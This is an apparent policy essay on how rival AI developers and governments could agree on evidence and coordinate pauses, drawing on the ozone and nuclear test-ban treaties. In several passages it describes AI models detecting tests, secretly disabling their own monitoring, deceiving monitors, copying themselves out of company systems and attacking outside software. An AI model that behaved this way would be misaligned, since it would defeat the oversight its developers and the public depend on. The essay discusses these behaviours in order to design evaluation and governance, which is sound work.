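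Governments agreed to limit CFCs despite the uncertain evidence partly because DuPont, the largest producer, had changed its position. In 1986, two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC use would significantly damage the ozone layer under almost every assumption they tried. In the *Du Pont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* (1986), the company still saw no immediate danger, but said that science could not define a safe rate of growth with certainty. It now treated this uncertainty as a reason to limit CFCs, having previously treated it as a reason to leave them alone.

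Maxwell and Briscoe argue that profit mattered too. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with poor margins. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, but nobody would buy them while CFCs were available, so it needed governments to create a market for them. An international limit, unlike an American law, would also bind its European competitors.

Stronger evidence soon followed. That September, a research aircraft flew into the Antarctic ozone hole and measured chlorine monoxide, a product of the reaction that destroys ozone, at about 500 times its normal level. The high readings came just where ozone dropped sharply, the chemistry magazine C&EN (1988) reported. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, announced its review of all the earlier measurements, which found that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3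 percent since 1969, and by up to 6 percent in winter.

On March 4, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, had written to three senators who wanted the company to stop making CFCs. He repeated the company's 1975 promise but wrote that the evidence did not yet call for dramatic cuts, according to *Du Pont*, a critical paper from Greenpeace. Within a week of the panel's report, DuPont decided to end CFC production altogether.

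DuPont said that it had made a conditional promise, waited thirteen years for the evidence and then kept its word, and one of its officials testified that nobody had discussed money that week. Maxwell and Briscoe are unconvinced, because the company had been moving towards substitutes since 1986 and knew that the panel's findings would soon bring stricter rules. The timing suggests that the report determined when DuPont acted, but it doesn't show whether DuPont would have acted at all without substitutes to sell. It may also have helped that DuPont's managers heard the panel's conclusions from their own employee, who was the panel's only industry member and one of the two scientists who had done the 1986 calculations.

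The treaty also provided for new evidence. In 1988 a working group set up four panels to review the science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and the member states approved them the next year, according to a document from UNEP, the UN's environment programme. Benedick considers this central to the Protocol's success. In London in 1990 the members replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. When a new UN assessment in 1991 found that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, DuPont moved its CFC deadline up to 1996, the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reported. The treaty's list of controlled chemicals grew from eight to nearly a hundred.

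Agreement on the science was never complete. In 1995, when the phase-out was well under way, the physicist Fred Singer still told a congressional hearing that there was no scientific consensus on ozone depletion, according to the American Institute of Physics. The governments needed their own advisers and the main producers to accept the evidence, but they did not need to persuade the remaining sceptics.

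It was also unknown how much chlorine the ozone layer could take before it reached a danger point. Benedick reports that chlorine over Antarctica had tripled without visible effect before the ozone suddenly collapsed. Judging by the laboratory games, negotiators facing such an uncertain threshold should have failed. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute the negotiators' success to the Protocol's restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out. A country that expected others to join would lose more from these restrictions than it gained by using CFCs freely, so joining was in its interest wherever the threshold lay.

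### How far AI resembles these cases

The most encouraging similarity is the small number of parties. Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated CFC production, three governments conducted the early test-ban talks, and only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. But an outsider can still undermine an agreement among a small group. France exploded its first bomb during the talks, in February 1960, and the Soviet Union later cited French testing as one of its reasons for ending its own moratorium. Chinese developers could have the same effect on an agreement among American developers.

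AI governance is further behind on measurement, because nobody can measure a model's alignment the way a scientist can measure the ozone above a weather station. Still, measuring underground explosions also looked hopeless to many people in 1959. An American panel then recommended raising annual spending on seismology from about $0.7 million to about $18 million, and the government provided money on that scale. Monitoring improved within a decade, which was soon enough to be useful but too late for the 1963 treaty. AI moves much faster, with new frontier models arriving every few months, whereas thirteen years passed between the theory about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and sixteen between the signing of the 150-kiloton treaty and its entry into force.

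Each treaty also let its parties continue by other means. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and after 1963 the nuclear powers could still test underground. The chiefs of the American armed forces supported the 1963 treaty only on condition that a large underground programme continued. AI developers may similarly find it easiest to accept limits that leave them another route to better models. For example, a cap on pretraining loss would still let them improve models through reinforcement learning. But such limits may not slow development. The 1963 treaty greatly reduced fallout, but Richards and Zavales conclude that it had little effect on the development of weapons. A pause in training the most capable models would have to close the alternative routes as well, and unlike the chemical companies, no AI developer has a safer product that does the same job and sells for more.

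The largest difference between these cases and AI may be the value of winning. A student who bought no chips saved at most €11, and a CFC producer that ignored the Protocol would have kept some sales of a barely profitable chemical. A developer that keeps training while its rivals pause might gain a lasting advantage over everyone else, which is why the lone racer in the two-lab example wins the whole market. To deter such a developer, trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol would have to take away more than it hoped to win. Governments might try to deny it advanced computer chips or customers, but this would do little to deter a developer that expected its next model to make it independent of both.

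## Who could produce evidence that rivals accept?

In 1988 American and Soviet specialists measured each other's nuclear explosions side by side, so neither government had to take the other's word for the result. Rival AI developers have no such arrangement. Each holds its own test results, and its rivals have good reason to doubt its account of them, so someone they all trust would have to examine the results.

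An evaluator whose evidence rivals would accept needs access to the relevant models and records, including models that the public can't use. It needs enough competence to tell a real finding from the result of a badly designed test. It also has to be independent of any one party, and free to publish its findings or at least share them with the other parties. These requirements conflict, because a company usually decides who may examine its unreleased models, and an evaluator who annoys the company may lose access.

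Even slight doubts about an evaluator's independence can make its findings much less convincing. Suppose B puts the chance that alignment is hard at 10 percent, and an evaluator then reports something alarming at A. A competent and honest evaluator would report this 80 percent of the time if alignment is hard and 5 percent of the time if it is easy. B's estimate should rise to 64 percent, enough for B to want a joint pause. But if B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A wants to raise an alarm and the evaluator will go along with it, its estimate rises only to 28 percent.

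### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety tester who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that, as a first step, every frontier developer take in a team of these evaluators. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models during training as well as afterwards. Amodei called this the key step in making it possible to verify any promise to slow down, and committed Anthropic to it whatever other companies did.

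Checking that others keep their promises may be more useful to a rival than any test result. At a risk of 70 percent, A will pause only if it is at least 60 percent confident that B will pause too. An evaluator inside B could see whether B's training runs had stopped. If A trusted that evaluator, it would no longer have to guess whether B had paused.

Outside testers used to see a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A model may do serious damage while only the company is using it, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testers can't see those by questioning the model. A model may also recognise that it is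 being tested. The problem behind the Hugging Face incident arose long before the model was finished, and Apollo argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but all three reasons hold even if readers don't take its word for them.

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that the consulting firm Accenture would test its models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

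In October, Anthropic gave access to METR, the nonprofit that helped develop the first if-then commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that SecureBio, which works on biological risks, is also evaluating Anthropic's models, and that Anthropic is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

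*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. But according to EconoTimes, Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. A rival will therefore see METR's conclusions, but perhaps not all the reasons for them.

Other developers have at least promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that by the end of September, frontier companies had committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment. Some, including OpenAI, had published principles for outside assessments. Apollo warns that these commitments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the people who make decisions about frontier models ignore their findings.

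Apollo would have evaluators try to verify or refute each of the developer's own safety claims. This would suit a rival well because an evaluator can report that a claim such as "The company's monitors cover every internal use of its models" is true or false without describing the models.

### A referee whom the company chose

The obvious objection is that Anthropic chose its own evaluator. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. SE Gyges replies that METR lacks the independence and staff for such a role, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some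 of those employees. Similar ties might require an accountant to decline an audit.

Most of this is right. Six people can't follow everything in a company that has recruited thousands. Anthropic itself says independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, yet METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. Accenture helps companies and governments adopt AI, so it too could lose business if an evaluation frightens its customers.

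METR's record is better than the objection suggests, though. When it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about AI taking over research and development, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was very low. But it also stated publicly that the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this and that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version, which an evaluator bent on pleasing its host would not have done.

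The direction of any bias also matters. A company selling a model usually wants to hear that the model is safe, so reassurance from a friendly evaluator is weaker evidence than reassurance from a stranger. A warning from a friendly evaluator is stronger evidence, because the evaluator had reasons to keep quiet. B should therefore take METR seriously if METR ever announces that Anthropic's models are out of control, and should be more careful when METR finds that everything is in order. The warning matters more for a trigger, while the reassurance matters more when deciding whether to resume work after a pause.

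Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though Desai's own firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from an accreditation rule. Accreditation would address evaluators' competence, but it would do less to stop a company from choosing the most lenient accredited firm. A more direct remedy would be for A and B to agree on a list of evaluators, and for each to choose some of the team that works inside the other. If all of A's evaluators then reached the same conclusion, B could not easily attribute this to A having picked friendly evaluators.

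### Letting government institutes decide

Government safety institutes depend less on a company's goodwill if the law gives them access. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, would also let these institutes decide when the risk has become unacceptable. The Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* summarises how this would work.

1. The institutes set a threshold of computing power, and revise it as needed. Any model above it comes under the treaty, whether a company or an army is training it.
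2. Institutes or other public bodies test each such model at intervals during development, with partial or full access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms may check the developer's security and management.
3. The institutes may also demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are below a stated level.
4. If the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, the member states must make sure that development pauses.

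States would watch for cheating by tracking sales and shipments of chips, looking for large data centres from afar and inspecting sites. The Observatory thinks the treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China took part.

In the two-lab example, an institute would replace each lab's private judgment with a ruling that binds both. B would only have to believe that A was under the same ruling and that somebody would enforce it, even if B doubted that alignment is hard.

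But the recommendations contain two different burdens of proof. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that a developer must stop unless it can convince them. States also have to act if the institutes determine that the risk *is* unacceptable, which suggests that the developer may continue until then. These rules conflict when the institutes are unsure whether the risk is unacceptable.

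Numerical risk limits would not remove this problem. The Observatory points to nuclear power, where the American regulator's goal is to keep the chance of core damage in a new reactor below 1 in 10,000 a year. Confirming with 95 percent confidence that a reactor meets that goal would take about 30,000 years of accident-free operation if observation were the only evidence. Reactor engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other components. Nobody has comparable figures for the components of an AI model.

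The summary also gives no rule for what happens when institutes disagree, and the choice of rule would make an enormous difference. Take three institutes that each recognise a dangerous model 70 percent of the time and wrongly condemn a safe one 10 percent of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, the results are:

| Institutes needed to order a pause | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
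|---|---|---|
| Any one | 97% | 27% |
| Any two | 78% | 3% |
| All three | 34% | 0.1% |

A majority vote among the three institutes has two weaknesses. The first is that a model that can recognise a test may fool all three at once, and then the second and third opinions add nothing. The second is that if the institutes are American, British and Chinese, China will expect the other two to vote together, and it is unlikely to let them shut down its best laboratory. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) outlines a stricter treaty in which the United States and China govern by unanimous consent, so either could block a decision.

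As a compromise, any single institute could order a short pause, perhaps thirty days, but would need a second institute's agreement to extend it. According to the figures in the table, the initial pause would catch nearly every dangerous model. It would also hold up about a quarter of safe models for a month, which is a serious delay when new models arrive every few months, but much less serious than an indefinite halt.

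Government institutes aren't neutral either, since each belongs to a state that may want its own companies to win. Their competence is less of a worry than it was, because the UK's institute worked out why Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project. However, the institute had also set up the faulty test in which the attack happened.

### Scientific assessment

The *International AI Safety Report* comes closer to neutrality than any company's evaluator or any one country's institute. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, each nominated a member of its advisory panel, as did the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The panel advised, but the independent writers had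 the final say. Governments therefore could not remove sentences they disliked, but they are also less committed to the report than to the summaries of the UN's climate reports, which they approve line by line.

A panel like this helps because each government chooses a member who follows the arguments and can then vouch for them at home, much as DuPont had an employee on the Ozone Trends Panel.

The report can certify the state of the published science. It can establish that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and a rival would find it awkward to deny this afterwards. It can't certify that a particular unreleased model is dangerous, because its writers review research and have no right to enter a company and run tests. The evidence that matters most for a trigger is often private, and an annual review would cover it late even if the company eventually published it.

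The report would be more useful for settling questions of method in advance. It could specify, for example, how much a failed alignment test should count if the model had said it suspected it was being tested. Two labs that had already accepted the answer would have one fewer thing to dispute when such a result came in.

### Standards, alerts and a hotline

Developers could also produce evidence in a form that others can compare. OpenAI proposed a step toward this in September 2026, when it suggested that developers document safety and investigate misalignment incidents before continuing frontier training runs. If every company recorded such incidents in the same form, B could compare A's failures with its own and would find it harder to dismiss them as A's bad luck. The weakness is that each developer would be reporting on itself. An embedded evaluator who checked each report against the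 company's records would remove much of this weakness.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence tries to combine internal and external checks. ("Super intelligence" is simply President Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain.) The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the two-page document with Trump on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

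- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

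Each auditor reports to the board of the company it audits, so that company may be much better informed while its rivals learn nothing. But the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Those meetings may be the most useful part of the accord, since they could decide which findings the companies must share with each other. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

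The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 9, comes closer to sharing evidence because its signers promised to alert each other to serious incidents. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, although both companies had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier. Alerts shared only among the signers would do little to support a joint pause that Google would have to join.

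A separate channel, still in preparation, is an incident reporting hotline between the United States and China. Amodei welcomes the steps the White House took to establish it around a Chinese state visit in September. Claims made over a hotline come without proof, so if an American official said that American tests showed alignment to be hard, a Chinese official could reasonably suspect a trick to slow China down. A report that an American model had escaped and was attacking computers abroad would be more believable, because it would embarrass the caller and China could look for traces of the attack on its own networks. The hotline should therefore work better for accidents that cross borders than for the laboratory findings on which a judgment about alignment may depend.

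### Telling rivals in advance how one will read the evidence

All these arrangements try to get rivals to accept the same finding. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, suggests that rivals also tell each other beforehand how they would respond to it. Existing company policies do some of this, but mostly by naming a trigger. Mengesha wants companies to exchange the reasoning that leads from a signal to an action.

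Under the proposal, a public authority would keep a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel with rotating members would write the scenarios. One scenario might involve a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but fails to improve itself, leaving its danger unclear. Developers, cloud companies, critical infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a dated plan in a standard format, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. The scenarios might be public, with the plans shared only among participants.

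Suppose again that catastrophe occurs if alignment is hard but not if it is easy. In this example, there are two developers, and an evaluator finds a model secretly disabling its own monitoring.

In its filing, A puts the chance that alignment is hard at 50 percent. It considers such a finding four times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is not, so the finding would raise its estimate to 80 percent, and it would want to pause if B also paused. B starts at 20 percent and considers the finding only twice as likely if alignment is hard, because it suspects that models often do such things when they think their surroundings are fake. Its estimate would rise to 33 percent, and it would carry on.

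Without the exchange, A might have assumed that B would be equally alarmed, and paused alone. A now knows that B is less alarmed, and why. B explained in its filing that if a second evaluator, one B had helped to choose, found the same behaviour in ordinary use, B would treat the two findings together as eight times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is not. That would raise B's probability that alignment is hard to 67 percent. A agrees with the figure of eight, and the same evidence would raise A's probability to 89 percent.

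B, at 67 percent, would need to be about 71 percent confident that A would pause, while A, at 89 percent, would need to be only 16 percent confident that B would. B can see from A's filing that A, the more worried lab, would have little reason not to pause. B can therefore be fairly sure of A, which makes it safer for B to pause too. When the first finding arrives, the labs also don't need to spend months arguing about what it means, because they already know which further test would decide the matter.

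The dates on the filings also matter, because if B dismissed the second finding over a new flaw, A could point out that B had never mentioned that flaw before.

B could lie by promising to pause on weak evidence, just to get A to pause, or by demanding a second test that it expected nobody to run. Mengesha suggests that participants post bonds, which they would lose if their trigger occurred and they did nothing. In the two-lab example, the bond would have to be worth more than a fifth of the market at a risk of 40 percent, but above 60 percent the filing could be effective without a bond.

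Mengesha also explains why companies will resist. Vague plans keep a company's options open and help it bargain with regulators and competitors, while a written trigger reveals what it would sacrifice and limits its managers' choices. If the trigger goes off too easily, the company loses money and credibility. Mengesha argues that the scheme is still worthwhile without guaranteed cooperation, as long as it works better than having the important conversations for the first time during a crisis. That seems a fair standard. Public health already works this way. Countries have agreed in advance to report certain outbreaks to the World Health Organization within a fixed time, though they have not always done so promptly.

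### Chinese developers and institutes

Amodei says that an agreement among American companies would last only as long as their lead over China. Chinese developers therefore need to be able to check the evidence and supply some of it.

Chinese developers release the weights of many of their leading models, so anyone with enough computing power can test those models without asking permission. Outsiders rarely get that much access to the best American models. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic included models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in its simulations of misbehaviour. A Chinese institute could repeat those simulations, and if it got the same results from a Chinese model, nobody in Beijing could attribute them to American training methods.

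Chinese institutions can also assess AI risks. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published its own assessment of the risks from a range of advanced models, with yellow lines for early warning and red lines for intolerable danger. The World Internet Conference's largely Chinese group also called for thresholds of this kind, and American developers say they want something similar.

No American company is likely to give a Chinese institute employee-like access to its unreleased models, and the American government would probably forbid it. A Chinese company would have similar reasons to turn away METR. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* suggests that diplomacy was not making such access easier in 2026. The UN's talks on AI will resume in New York in May 2027, but a meeting of governments is poorly suited to examining a model.

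A joint experiment on a public model might be a better start. American and Chinese teams could take one open-weight Chinese model, agree on the scenarios, run them separately and publish both sets of results. Neither side would reveal a secret, and each would learn whether it could trust the other's methods. If the results differed, the teams could find out why before anything depended on them. The experiment would give officials in both countries a common test to ask for, though it would not show either country what the other was training in private.

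### What openness costs

Some safety information is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so Anthropic shows it to evaluators and lets them share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

This shifts the security problem to the evaluator. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later somebody systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes that neither incident exposed anything sensitive. But an evaluator with employee-like access to several frontier companies would hold secrets from all of them, and might be easier to steal from than any one of them. It would also be the best placed to compare their models, so rivals will have to choose between one such evaluator and several that each have only part of the information.

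Openness can also show rivals how close the race is, which made teams more reckless in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race. An evaluator can limit what rivals learn by reporting only whether a condition holds. Even that reveals something about a developer's progress when the condition concerns a skill such as hacking, but a finding about alignment reveals less. For example, "The model deceived its monitors, and retraining did not fix it" could describe a model well ahead of its rivals or slightly behind them.

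Redactions have the opposite fault. If Anthropic blacks out a paragraph of METR's report, OpenAI can't tell whether the paragraph contains a trade secret or the weak point in the argument. METR could say whether the redacted material would change a reader's conclusion. Better still, an evaluator OpenAI trusts could read the full text in confidence and check METR's answer.

How much secrecy a lab should give up depends on what it expects in return. In the two-lab example, at a risk of 70 percent, moving from a race to a joint pause is worth 25 to each lab, a quarter of the whole market. A could therefore give up secrets worth up to 25 without losing out if disclosure were certain to persuade B, but only up to 5 if the chance were one in five. A lab that knew beforehand what evidence its rival would accept could release only that evidence.

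## Can parties commit without agreeing on the evidence?

It may be years before anyone has evidence about alignment that a lab could release and its rival would accept, and the models that finally provide it could be the dangerous ones. Some people therefore want commitments that would work while the parties still disagree. Governments could halt development now, or developers could promise to pause if their rivals did. A regulator could require developers to show that a model is safe before continuing, or legislators could set the pace of development in advance. Others think a pause would do more harm than good, whatever triggered it.

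### Halting now

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose a treaty that would not require proof of danger. It would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until it could be built safely. They think that might take decades.

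The United States and China would lead the treaty's members and govern through a joint council. The main rules limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

- Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval, and inspectors monitor it.
- Training with fewer than 10²² operations needs no permission.

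The treaty would forbid anyone to train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using the models they already had. Members would track AI chips, and nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

The treaty would also ban research aimed at more capable general models. Scher and colleagues consider this regrettable but necessary, because better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train would take fewer than 10²² a little over four years later, and anyone could then train it without permission.

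The case for stopping so early is that nobody can predict how much training will produce a dangerous model. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. Waiting also makes a halt harder to enforce, because chips spread and governments may build secret data centres. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to control its use as well as further training.

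Governments could commit without agreeing that alignment is hard. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In the two-lab example, a 10 percent risk justifies a joint pause only if the labs also count the harm to the public. Even then, either lab would do better by secretly continuing, which is why so much of the treaty concerns inspection.

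States could also join for different reasons. One government might fear mass unemployment, another might fear terrorists with AI, and a third might worry that a rival's breakthrough would start a war. They would not need to agree on the evidence about alignment until someone proposed ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that members might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems and experts agreed that their methods worked. Leaders might add conditions about jobs or the concentration of power. If members still disagreed about the evidence at that stage, their disagreement would prolong the halt.

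Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, gives another reason not to wait in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He discusses an experiment in which students sat in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone acted 75 percent of the time, but students in company were much less likely to act, which Yudkowsky attributes to fear of looking foolish. He points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without losing face because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

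Yudkowsky expects no such alarm for AI. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes a line on what people who wait for one will do: "Not act until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

The events of September 2026 support his view only in part. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning. Like a fire alarm, a resignation is weak evidence that everyone hears about. So something like an alarm can go off, although this one only got the executives to endorse a slowdown.

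The fire alarm argument explains why waiting for consensus is dangerous, but it applies equally well in any year, so it doesn't help anyone decide when to stop. If the field had halted in 2017 because of it, researchers would not yet have had a general-purpose model to study.

The main objection to a halt is that governments don't want one. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to it. When they published the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still wrote that the political will did not exist. They propose building up to the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, and having a text ready in case leaders change their minds. They expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, so an immediate halt also depends on persuading people. Two rival governments would have to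 believe in a serious risk at the same time, though a 10 percent risk should be easier to establish than a 60 percent one.

The proposal may also be out of date. In his 2025 talk, Scher said that a ban on training could leave existing models in use because, as far as he knew, nobody had trained a dangerous one. In late 2026, however, some employees described their companies' internal models as hard to contain. If they are right, a halt would now also have to restrict the use of some existing models.

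### Pausing if the others pause

A developer could instead promise to pause when its rivals do. The trigger would then be the rivals' conduct, and inspectors can check whether a data centre is running a large training job much more easily than anyone can check whether alignment is hard.

Several developers have come close to promising this, as Hassabis and Amodei did in January 2026. Scientific American reports that Anthropic has floated "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI if the leading labs take part and can credibly show that they have slowed. In December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Sam Altman has been vaguer. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he told Fortune in September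 that companies needed to put egos and competition aside, and suggested that a coordinated plan might be coming.

Such a promise is attractive because parties can make it even when they disagree widely about the risk. In the two-lab example, a lab that puts the risk at 25 percent and a lab that puts it at 90 percent would both gain from a joint pause, so they could sign the same promise without settling who was right. Only the less worried lab would need the threat of a penalty to keep it from cheating. A lab that put the risk at 10 percent would not sign unless it also cared about the victims or feared a stricter law.

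Unless promises of this kind name the parties and a date, they can also leave everyone waiting for someone else to go first. The Montreal Protocol, for example, was to take effect on January 1, 1989, if at least eleven countries that together made up two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it. Developers could likewise agree to stop a particular kind of training on a set day if every company on a list had signed by then.

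A more serious objection is that a party gives up nothing by making a promise whose condition will never be met. Amodei endorsed a global freeze a week after writing that a pause was infeasible. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who has written two books on algorithms and society, told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's proposal was "a genuine call to slow down" and said Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

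This may be right about the motive, but a conditional promise can bind someone who never expected to have to keep it. If the United States and China did agree on inspections, Amodei would find it very hard to explain why Anthropic should carry on. Governments can also see from the promise that they would need to build a way to verify a freeze.

Scher's talk gives some idea of how feasible that is. He estimates that about three factories make the main component of nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips as they left. A data centre with 50,000 chips uses as much electricity as a fair-sized town and is hard to hide. To check what the chips are doing, inspectors could ask the owner for a record of every job and rerun a sample. If the owner had falsified 5 percent of the records, a random sample of 60 jobs would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false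 record.

Small data centres would be harder to find, and Scher calls verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points. Researchers can improve an algorithm without a large training run, so a promise that depends on conduct will work best for activities that use the most electricity.

### Making developers show that they are safe

Aircraft manufacturers have to satisfy a regulator before an airline can carry passengers in a new model, even if nobody has proved that the aircraft will crash. Huamani and Chan quote Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, who points out that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes.

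A similar rule for AI would forbid a developer from training or using a more capable model until it had shown that the model was safe enough. The parties could still disagree about alignment. A developer that thought the danger was imaginary would have to meet the same standard as everyone else, but it would need to convince only the regulator, not its rivals.

If developers had to prove their models safe, disputes over evidence would continue, but developers would have a strong reason to settle them. Suppose it takes six months to decide whether a model passed a test honestly or recognised that it was being tested. If critics have to prove danger, people use a model that may be dangerous for those six months. DuPont could likewise keep selling CFCs during the thirteen years that scientists argued about ozone. If the developer has to prove safety, a model that may be harmless sits idle until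 the question is settled, so the developer will pay for better tests and let outsiders see the data.

The developer would also have a strong reason to produce reassuring results. It could run many tests and submit only the ones its model passed, or train the model on material that resembled the tests. The rule would therefore need independent evaluators who chose the tests and kept them secret.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how much such a system would help if outside assessors estimated the risk from each company and a government capped it. In the group's worked example, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 40 percent (Gan, 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*). Both figures are judgments rather than measurements. Even on the group's own assumptions, the assessors would miss most of the remaining risk.

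Critics object that the standard could be impossible to meet, which would turn a safety rule into a permanent ban. If a developer had to wait until experts agreed that alignment methods worked, a few determined sceptics could delay it for decades. Belrose (2023) argues in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that because governments don't pause most new technologies, those who want to pause AI should have to show that the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks.

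That fairly describes how governments treat software, but not how they treat medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors. People who disagree about which group AI belongs in mostly disagree about how dangerous it is. A regulator could limit the harm from a mistaken standard by publishing it in advance, answering each application within a fixed time and explaining any refusal. It would still have to decide how much proof was enough, but one authority can decide that even if the rivals never agree. A company that adopts the rule alone can't expect the same result, as Anthropic concluded when it rewrote its policy.

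### Fixing the pace in advance

Legislators could also slow development without making the slowdown depend on any finding. On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
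2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models. The government can block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement.
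5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle leaves the burden of proof largely with the government, which must decide that a risk is unacceptable before it can block anything. The fourth and fifth would apply whatever the tests found. Amodei wants all this in law because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. He would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

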